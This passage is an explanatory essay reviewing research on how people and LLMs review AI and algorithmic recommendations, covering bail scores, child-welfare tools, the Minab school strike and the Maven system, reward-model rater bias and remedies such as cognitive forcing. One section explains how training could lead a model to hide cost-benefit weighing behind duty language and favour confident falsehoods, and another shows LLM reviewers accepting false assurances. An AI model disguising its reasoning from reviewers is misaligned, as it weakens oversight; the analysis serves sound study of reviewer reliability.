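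Angelova and colleagues estimated how often defendants whom the algorithm would release would commit misconduct if all of them were released. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so judges see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. For example, a strict judge might release 70 per cent of this group, and 12 per cent of those released might commit misconduct. A second judge might release 80 per cent, with a misconduct rate of 13 per cent, and a third might release 90 per cent, with a rate of 14 per cent. Extending the trend suggests that the rate would be 15 per cent if a judge released everyone in the group. The researchers repeated this for many risk-score cut-offs, to match the different judges' release rates.

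In a study of bail decisions, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

These results depend on the extrapolation. Without it, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. But several ways of extrapolating gave similar results, as did counting only missed court dates or only new arrests. The results also depend on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who released a mother to keep her children out of care might score badly, even though many people would admire the decision. However, the law did not allow judges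 to release defendants for that reason, and the results were similar across defendants of different races, ages and levels of education.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

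After hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges also became much more likely to detain people whose records suggested low risk. The added detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct among the people these judges released.

### A trial that favours the judges

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these findings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In each case, a judge decided whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. A random draw determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score based on age and criminal history.

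Judges setting bail departed from the score's recommendation in roughly 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points and did not make their decisions detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that, compared with the judges, the score alone would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would not have been arrested again. Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, was too harsh in the same way.

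The studies differ in their risk tools and locations, but also in what they test. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well an algorithm ranks defendants by risk and don't penalize it for recommending detention too often. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the full recommendation, including the algorithm's threshold between release and bail. An algorithm could rank defendants better than most judges do and still have a worse threshold. A sensible override policy might therefore let judges decide how much risk to tolerate but give them less freedom to change the algorithm's ranking.

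The Wisconsin judges' advantage also depends on a moral judgment. Over the whole sample, the evidence clearly favours the judges only if imposing cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, it is unclear which is better, though the evidence doesn't clearly favour the score at any ratio. As with the choice between liver patients, we can't determine the right ratio from records alone.

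### A recommendation as cover

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a Kentucky policy change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges there already had access to an algorithm's risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk, but it did not change how risk was calculated.

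After the new recommendations began, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50 per cent compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. The recommendations should have changed nothing if judges cared about the algorithm only for its predictions. The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so some of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she estimates that the recommendations themselves raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, those just below the line between moderate and high risk.

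In a further check, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among people charged with minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors, such as past convictions or missed court dates. Judges should have little need for an algorithm to see that these people are low-risk.

Albright argues that judges became more lenient because a recommendation lowers their liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge, but some of that blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation if the state had recommended release. This would explain why leniency rose even where judges learned nothing new about the risk. But Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted, and complied out of respect for policy or to avoid standing out.

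In either case, how often judges follow an algorithm is a poor measure of how much they trust it, because a judge can think the algorithm is crude and still follow it to avoid blame. The reviewers in the European experiment were anonymous and were not accountable for bad hires, so they did not have this reason to follow the AI.

Pretrial officers can also change an algorithm's recommendation before the judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial systems, including many of the officers who prepare risk scores. In Virginia, these officers can formally override the recommendation if they give written reasons. Many also acknowledged changing the information that goes into the score. The score counts defendants as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a relative. One officer cared only whether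 a person had a job that structured their time, not whether they paid tax on the income. A recommendation that a judge follows may therefore already reflect an officer's view of what the defendant deserves.

### Child welfare

The best evidence that overrides can help comes from child-welfare hotlines. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding whether the agency should investigate a report that a child may be in danger. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They also did not appear to follow the tool differently by race in a way that would add to existing injustice.

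*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the Allegheny tool's decisions alone would have been more racially unequal than those workers made with it. The researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier paper, and it held in updated data from the county.

Workers could narrow the racial gap without making more accurate decisions, for example by investigating more White families for no good reason. The finding about wrong scores is therefore better evidence that staff could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

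Algorithms can also correct human reviewers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. The study suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This is compatible with the Allegheny result, because a worker and a tool can each correct some of the other's errors.

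Hotline staff may have done better than most of the bail judges partly because they had useful information that the tool lacked. The tool relies partly on a family's past contact with public services, while the worker also knows what the caller has just reported. If a neighbour describes a child with fresh burns, a low score based on an empty file should carry little weight.

Staff also had reason to be suspicious of the tool. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), earlier research found that call screeners received little information about how it worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. They made a game of working out together what it was doing. A reviewer who has seen strange scores and discussed them with colleagues is better placed to spot the next one than a study participant who sees only three recommendations.

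Extra information can't be the whole explanation, though, because bail judges also knew things their algorithm did not, and most of them used that knowledge badly. The judges' extra information may have been less useful, or their algorithm may have been better and left less room for improvement. Angelova and colleagues also use a harder test, whether a judge beats the algorithm across all cases, while the hotline study tests whether staff follow wrong scores less often than right ones. Hotline workers could pass the easier test and still do worse overall than the tool alone.

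Riley also notes that, in earlier research, judges' overrides sometimes disadvantaged Black defendants, while overrides in child welfare may have reduced racial disparities. Letting reviewers override a tool therefore doesn't reliably make decisions more or less fair. The effect depends largely on which way the tool errs and what reviewers believe about the people it scores.

### Aversion, prejudice, incentives or habit?

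Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their reviewers showed algorithm aversion. In one sense the reviewers did, since they preferred their own judgement to that of an AI that would have earned them more. But they never learned how well they or the AI were doing, so they may have thought their own judgement was better. In interviews with 13 of them, people expressed doubt about the AI's competence, saying that they could judge individual cases better, especially qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview.

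The experiment does not suggest a particular aversion to machine moral judgement. If participants cared about the morality of the AI's recommendations, they should have followed the openly discriminatory AI less, but they did not. Many may have seen nothing wrong with its criteria, since only 17 per cent rated gender as irrelevant and only 10 per cent said the same of nationality when asked about their own preferences before choosing.

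The reviewers' own prejudices partly explain whom they chose, but not why they ignored the AI. Those who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. One reading is that reviewers applied the same preferences to every choice and the AI did little to reduce their effect. This is simpler than the conference paper's account, in which reviewers overrode the fair AI to suit their discriminatory preferences.

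Incentives are the most likely explanation for the change in Kentucky, where judges got a new reason to be lenient but no new method of predicting risk. Incentives may matter in companies too. The professionals interviewed after the European experiment put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Reviewers with that attitude will probably correct a discriminatory AI only if their employer wants them to.

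Habit could explain much of what the weaker bail judges did. They gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and they relied more on money bail. A judge who has treated out-of-state defendants as a flight risk for twenty years may keep doing so whatever the report recommends. This would lead to many bad overrides even if the judge had no hostility to algorithms.

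The pretrial officers Riley studied come closest to objecting on moral grounds. Some altered or resisted risk scores that offended their sense of duty or morality. But the officer who disliked the definition of employment was objecting to the rule, and would presumably have disliked it just as much if a colleague had applied it on a paper form.

None of these studies can rule out aversion to machines, because none compared an algorithm's recommendation with an identical one from a person. A court could make that comparison without deceiving anyone. Pretrial officers would review the algorithm's recommendations and endorse those they agreed with. The court would then randomly choose whether the judge saw each endorsed recommendation under the officer's name or the algorithm's. If judges departed more often from the ones under the algorithm's name, the source would be the reason. But the judges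 would need to face the same blame for a bad outcome under either name. Otherwise, the test would measure how well each name protects them from blame.

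## How could moral distrust and factual trust distort a review of AI outputs?

Researchers have mostly studied moral distrust and misplaced factual trust in different people doing different tasks, so their combined effect on one reviewer has to be inferred from that evidence. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

### Arguing about the wrong part

Most recommendations contain a factual premise and a moral weighing of the things at stake. In the earlier example of an AI that advises against parole, the premise is that the prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, and the weighing is that this risk outweighs his interest in release.

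Suppose the 30 per cent rests partly on two burglary convictions in his file, and one of them belongs to another man with the same name. A board member who dislikes computers deciding who goes free will probably object to how the AI weighed the risk. She may ask whether a 30 per cent risk justifies another year in a cell, or whether the AI took his daughter into account. These are good questions, but in asking them she accepts the 30 per cent without checking it. If she then agrees with the AI, he stays in prison because of someone else's burglary, even though she feels she reviewed the case thoroughly.

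Her moral distrust may even leave her too little time to check the facts. If she spends nine of her ten minutes on the moral weighing, she has one minute left for the facts in the file.

### Ten thousand recommendations

In a hypothetical case, an AI makes 10,000 recommendations. In 15 per cent the premise is false, and in 5 per cent the weighing is so unreasonable that hardly anyone would defend it. The two faults occur independently. The reviewer catches 20 per cent of the false premises and 70 per cent of the bad weighings. She also wrongly objects to 2 per cent of the sound premises and 25 per cent of the sound weighings. Any objection blocks the recommendation.

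A recommendation passes only if she objects to neither part, so its chance of passing is the product of two probabilities.

| Recommendation | Number | Chance of passing | Passed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts sound | 8,075 | 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735 | 5,935 | 2,140 |
| False premise only | 1,425 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.600 | 855 | 570 |
| Bad weighing only | 425 | 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294 | 125 | 300 |
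| Both parts flawed | 75 | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.240 | 18 | 57 |

The reviewer approves about 998 of the 1,925 flawed recommendations, and 873 of those have a false premise. She also blocks 2,140 sound recommendations, more than twice the number of flawed ones she blocks. Her review lowers the share of flawed recommendations only from 19 per cent to 14 per cent, though her employer might think her strict because she blocks almost a third of everything she sees.

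If we swap the two error rates, 5 per cent of the premises are false and 15 per cent of the weighings are bad. There are still 1,925 flawed recommendations, but only about 692 pass, because more of the errors are of the kind the reviewer guards against, even though she is no better at reviewing. The harm she does therefore depends on how the system's errors are divided between premises and weighings.

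The two kinds of error also tend to arise differently. Each case brings new facts, so false premises will usually be scattered across cases. A weighing often comes from one policy that the system applies to every case, so a bad policy may produce thousands of bad weighings in a row. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of them would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

Some of her success is luck. She blocks 570 recommendations whose only flaw is a false premise, but she notices the false premise in only 285 of them. She blocks the other 285 because she objects to their weighing, which is sound. If the developer adjusted the weighing and resubmitted these recommendations, the false premises would still be there.

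For the same reason, reducing her moral distrust without improving her fact-checking would let more errors through.

| Change to the reviewer | Flawed recommendations passed | Sound recommendations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 998 | 2,140 |
| Wrongly objects to 5% of sound weighings instead of 25% | 1,226 | 557 |
| Catches 70% of false premises instead of 20% | 452 | 2,140 |
| Both changes | 538 | 557 |

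Persuading the reviewer to stop objecting to sound moral judgements would save almost 1,600 good recommendations from rejection, but it would also let through 228 more bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the recommendations do, since the extra bad ones might do little harm if they concern library fines but be disastrous if they concern air strikes.

The example may also exaggerate how carefully real reviewers guard against bad weighings, since Landes and colleagues found that people followed moral advice from a chatbot they had rated as poor. Suppose the reviewer says she distrusts the AI's morals but in practice checks its weighings no more strictly than its premises, catching 20 per cent of the bad ones and objecting to 2 per cent of the sound ones. She would pass about 1,498 flawed recommendations and block about 320 sound ones. That is far fewer sound recommendations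 blocked than in the original example, but she would stop less than a quarter of the flawed ones.

### A value choice that looks like a measurement

Even a reviewer whose moral distrust does affect her decisions can miss a bad weighing if she doesn't recognise it as one. Take Daniel and Ruth, the two patients who match the same liver. He has the better chance of surviving five years (85 per cent against 70), but she has waited longer (two years against six months). A hospital could combine survival and waiting time into one score out of 100, giving Daniel 25 points for his six months and Ruth 100 for her two years. If survival counts for 90 per cent of the score and waiting for 10 per cent, the totals are

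Daniel: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 25 = 79

Ruth: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73

If survival counts for 70 per cent and waiting for 30 per cent, Daniel gets 67 and Ruth gets 79. The weights determine who receives the liver, but a surgeon who sees only "Daniel 79, Ruth 73" might mistake the scores for test results.

Cut-offs can hide a value choice too. Suppose that keeping a prisoner who would not have reoffended does one unit of harm, and releasing one who does reoffend does k units. If the chance of reoffending is p, keeping him in prison does less expected harm when

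p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

A cut-off of 25 per cent therefore makes sense if a new offence is three times as bad as a needless year in prison. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off should be 50 per cent, and a man with a 30 per cent risk should be released. Classing him as "high risk" sounds like a statement of fact, but it depends on a moral judgment about how bad each outcome is.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because any system that ranks people needs weights and any system that recommends yes or no needs a cut-off. The way these are presented could affect how closely people examine them, since Castelo and colleagues found that people relied more on an algorithm's stock forecast after reading that share prices depend on numerical indicators and not on feelings. If a technical format led the reviewer to treat every weighing as a fact, she would again pass about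 1,498 flawed recommendations instead of 998. If reviewers kept rejecting a product on moral grounds, its developer would have a commercial reason to prefer that format.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American air strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People disagree about how much AI was to blame.

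American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as the US Defense Department's flagship AI-enabled software platform. Palantir, a data analytics company, is its main contractor. In Iran, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons.

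EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The sources said that military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and that Maven included the site among its recommended targets. They also said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this omission partly to staff cuts. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting.

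If these accounts are right, the fatal error was the false premise that the building was a Guard Corps facility. An officer could have thought hard about whether destroying such a facility was worth the danger to people nearby and still approved the strike, because weighing the harms would not have revealed that the building was a school full of children.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and describes the early speculation about AI as wrong. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was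 betrayed by AI*.

A human can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on a recommendation, and software can work as designed while passing on a wrong label. It is harder to tell whether Maven made the mistake more likely to get through. The record was out of date before any software processed it, and officers working from the same record by hand might have chosen the same target. O'Connor mentions the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew that had no AI.

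The software could have made things worse in two ways, one of which is speed. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this type of error.

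Combining sources can also hide how weak one of them is. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites reports that Maven adopted the wrong classification without verification. A reviewer who sees an old database entry on the same screen as that morning's drone footage may assume that both are equally current.

Minab illustrates only the factual half of the problem, because none of these accounts describes staff distrusting Maven's moral judgement. It also suggests that reviewers may miss false premises because they lack independent evidence, whether or not they trust the machine. A reviewer can't tell that a record is outdated by looking at it again. She needs another source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the town.

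### Ratings that train models

The same biases could affect the raters whose judgements AI companies use to train models. Raters often compare two answers and choose the better one. The standard model of such comparisons, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. If one answer is a point ahead, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is two points ahead, 88 per cent. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons so that it predicts the scores of new answers, then train the AI to produce answers that score well.

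Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters. Suppose raters dislike all AI text and mark every answer down by 0.5. The difference is (rA − 0.5) − (rB − 0.5) = rA − rB, so the penalty cancels. General distrust of machines should therefore do little to distort a comparison between two AI answers. It would distort the comparison more if one answer came from a person and raters could tell which.

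A penalty that applies to only some AI answers does not cancel out when raters compare them. Garcia and colleagues linked words such as "lives" and "save" with disagreement, so raters may dislike cost-benefit language. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A uses such language and loses 0.5 points for it. A then wins only 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 38 per cent of the time. The comparisons alone cannot separate this dislike from a real difference in quality, and collecting more of them only makes the estimate of the penalty more precise.

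Training can turn a mild preference into almost a rule. In one common method, developers reward the AI for high scores but penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. If cost-benefit wording lowers an answer's score by 0.5, raters would choose the cost-benefit answer 38 per cent of the time. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of such wording by e^(−0.5/β). A model that used it in half of its answers would end up using it in fewer than one in 100 if β is 0.1, and in about 27 per cent if β is 0.5.

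What the AI learns also depends on what raters objected to. If they disliked only the words, the AI could keep weighing costs and benefits but describe its conclusions in terms of duty and care, making the weighing harder for a later reviewer to recognise. If they disliked the weighing itself, the AI's advice would become less utilitarian, which would not necessarily be a mistake.

Too much trust on matters of fact would add a different distortion. Suppose a false claim costs an answer two points with raters who notice it and nothing with those who don't, and only 20 per cent notice. An otherwise identical answer without the false claim would win

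0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

or 58 per cent of the time, which the reward model would record as a lead of about 0.31 points. Since cost-benefit wording costs 0.5 points, the AI would score higher for a falsehood in the language of duty than for the truth in the language of costs and benefits.

The arithmetic is much better supported than any estimate of how large these penalties are in real training data. The experiments on blind ratings of moral advice did not use the comparisons that companies train on, and some found that readers preferred the AI's text. They still give a sense of scale, since the drop of about seven percentage points that Meincke and colleagues found when they added source labels is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.28. But that penalty was on AI as a source, and it cancels when both answers come from an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer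 confident answers whether or not they are correct, which is closer to the factual half of the problem.

A company could look for the moral penalty in data it already has. It would select pairs of answers that reach the same verdict on the same moral question, have people who haven't seen the ratings mark which answers use cost-benefit language, and check whether those answers win less than half of the time. Those answers might also be longer or more formal, so the company could run a better test by rewriting each answer with and without cost-benefit language and collecting new ratings.

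### When the reviewer is an LLM

Developers also use LLMs to rate and check AI outputs. An LLM can read far more than a person can, but it might have its own biases about machines. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in mid-2024. For each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music, they asked each model 100 times to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on a scale from 1 to 100. Every model rated the human higher on average, by between 5.14 and 30.68 points.

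In each trial, the researchers then showed an LLM ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had it bet 100 dollars on one of them for the next prediction. One was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The algorithm was better in half of the trials, so a perfect judge would have bet on it half of the time. The LLMs bet on it about 70 per cent of the time when the task was predicting students' performance or criminals' reoffending. The preference was weakest for diagnosing heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8 per cent of the time and the human 34.6 per cent.

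Even when the human was the better predictor, the smaller models bet on the algorithm about 68 per cent of the time, and the larger ones about a quarter of the time. Poor counting alone can't explain this, because the models as a group showed no consistent preference for either predictor when Bo and colleagues described both as algorithms.

The ratings and the bets do not strictly contradict each other, because the models rated experts and algorithms in general but were given a track record before they bet. Still, a developer who relied on the ratings would have wrongly expected the models to undervalue algorithms, since most of them undervalued people when betting.

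The pattern did not last when the researchers repeated the tests in January 2026 on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in trust was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. They also bet much better. The researchers estimated that even the smaller models chose the human about 93 per cent of the time when the human was the better predictor. A slight lean towards algorithms remained but fell just short of statistical significance. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias measured in one generation of models will persist in the next, or even favour the same side. The bets were all about predictions, so they can't show whether an LLM treats a machine's moral judgements differently from its factual claims.

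### Reassuring claims and alarming ones

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026), a study of computer security, suggests that whether an LLM checks a factual claim depends on what the claim is. Liu and Gao gave LLMs short pieces of computer code to examine, some with a known security flaw and some in which programmers had repaired it, along with notes from a tool that analyses code. Some notes were true. Others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present (false assurances) or that an existing check was missing (false alarms). Reading the code was enough to expose either kind of falsehood.

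One model, deepseek-chat, found 75 per cent of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64 per cent when they contained false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, the share of repaired code that it correctly passed as safe rose from 67 to 79 per cent, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it then found. It disputed the notes in 80 per cent of its answers when the notes contained a false alarm, but in only 28 per cent when they contained a false assurance.

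Liu and Gao then tested seven other models. On average, false assurances shifted the models' verdicts towards the false claim by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. The one exception was a model that called almost everything vulnerable, and neither kind of falsehood changed its verdicts much.

Deepseek-chat could spot most false assurances but often didn't check them. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. Difficulty may still play some part, because one example is enough to confirm that a check exists, while confirming that it is missing requires reading everything. The notes always came from a tool, so the study can't show whether the models would have accepted notes from a human colleague as readily.

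If people behave the same way here, the 20 per cent catch rate in the example of 10,000 recommendations would be an average of two quite different rates. A parole file that wrongly lists a second burglary gives the prisoner's lawyer an obvious thing to check, while a board member who wants to release him has no reason to look further if the file wrongly lists no convictions. The record at Minab may have falsely reassured staff, since they would have taken a label confirming that a site was military to mean that somebody had already settled the question.

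Telling an LLM to be sceptical did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found despite false assurances by 18 percentage points on the first set of code, but the gain on new code was small enough to be due to chance. Making verification a separate step worked better. The model first checked each assurance against the code, then judged the code with a list of the assurances that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired code, this raised the share of flaws it found despite false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, and it did no measurable harm when the assurances were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained half as much, which could also have been due to chance.

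## What makes reviewers better at knowing when to overrule an AI?

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to make people more willing to use algorithms. On average, these methods reduced algorithm aversion only slightly (an effect size of 0.23). Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect size of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective.

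Neither step helps a reviewer tell whether a particular output is right. In the earlier example, an AI gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The table compares its reviewer with two imaginary versions of her, one who is merely more willing to accept the AI's answers and one who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers caught (of 20) | Final decisions right |
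|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Less averse | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Better at discriminating | 76 | 10 | 86 |

A reviewer who becomes less averse to the AI makes more correct decisions than before, because the AI is usually right. But she also over-relies on it more, catching two of its errors instead of five. If her employer wants her there to catch errors, reducing her aversion has made her worse at the job.

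Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that expose this problem: how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. A remedy that only raises trust should improve the first and worsen the second. Across the 22 experiments they reviewed, some intervention or condition improved reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

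### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. One possible remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer first. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Other versions impose a delay or ask the reviewer why the AI might be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

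*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than showing people explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that forcing also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. If reviewers accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, they have become more suspicious of the AI but no better at telling when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis still count forcing among the interventions that helped.

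Forcing methods don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk that psychiatric patients will be violent, in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Forcing also takes time and reduces goodwill. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that the versions that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find most frustrating. A recruiter with 300 CVs to read will be tempted to type any answer first just to see the AI's.

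### Explanations and feedback

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. In the earlier parole example, the AI's estimate rested partly on a burglary by another man with the same name. If the explanation linked each conviction to the court record, a board member could spot the wrong date of birth in a minute. If the explanation were a chart of forty weighted factors, checking it might take longer than judging the case from scratch, and she might take the chart as a sign of careful work.

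Explanations can backfire. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while showing sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved calibration.

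Reviewers may notice that an AI is flawed and still fail to correct it. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both bias detection and decisions.

Walter thinks feedback is most promising where the algorithm, the task and the reviewer all stay the same. Feedback also depends on observable outcomes. A bail judge can learn which released defendants missed court, but not what the detained ones would have done, so ordinary feedback would identify her mistaken releases but not her mistaken detentions.

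### Rewards and hidden sources

Paying people for accuracy makes checking more worthwhile, but Marcoccia and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced reliance on an AI that was usually wrong. A reward can't help much if the reviewer has no way to check. Incentives can also do harm if they are tied to the wrong thing. For example, an employer who punishes bad overrides more than bad approvals gives reviewers a reason to approve everything.

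Hiding the source of advice keeps reviewers from favoring or discounting it because of where it came from. Removing the source labels made an AI's ethical advice more popular in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, but reviewers who like AI advice more won't necessarily catch more of its errors.

Hiding the source also has a drawback, because a reviewer who knows that an argument came from an AI, and that the AI often misses notes deep in a file, will look for them. One compromise would be to hide the source while she judges the written argument, then reveal it before she decides how thoroughly to search the file.

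### Separate checks and planted errors

If reviewers assessed an AI's factual premise separately from its moral weighing, their moral objections would not displace their check of the facts. Better fact-checking more than halved the flawed approvals in the invented example of 10,000 recommendations, but it is unclear whether separate review would achieve a similar reduction.

Some evidence comes from related tasks. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at verifying a data analysis when it was divided into editable steps and assumptions. Liu and Gao improved one language model's reviews of computer code by having it check factual claims in a separate step. For human reviewers, a second step takes time or extra staff. Someone must also decide what counts as a fact, which is hard for a label such as "high risk" because it combines an estimate with a moral cut-off.

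Planting known errors is mainly a way to measure reviewers. A supervisor adds some wrong outputs to the queue, counts how many the reviewer catches, and withdraws the missed ones before they take effect. Skitka's flight simulator similarly included 12 faults among 100 events. The supervisor also needs to check how the reviewer handles outputs known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

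A fair test needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 per cent. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers in practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who seldom need to intervene lose the skill to do so, and that people who must approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses. But planted errors prepare reviewers only for the kinds of mistake the supervisor has thought of. Staff who had practised on misread satellite images might still have accepted an out-of-date record like the one blamed for the Minab strike.

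### The bias exercise in the hiring experiment

In the American hiring experiment, where people's choices closely followed a biased AI's, some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others afterwards. The test takes about five minutes and measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low social status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13 per cent when the test came first.

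The paper by Wilson and colleagues supports a weaker claim. Taking the test first changed how people's racial preferences differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons was statistically significant. The 13 per cent figure refers to a trend towards choices that go against stereotypes. For high-status jobs, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about that much. For Asian candidates, the change came from people favouring them less for low-status jobs, which is a strange thing to count as a reduction in bias.

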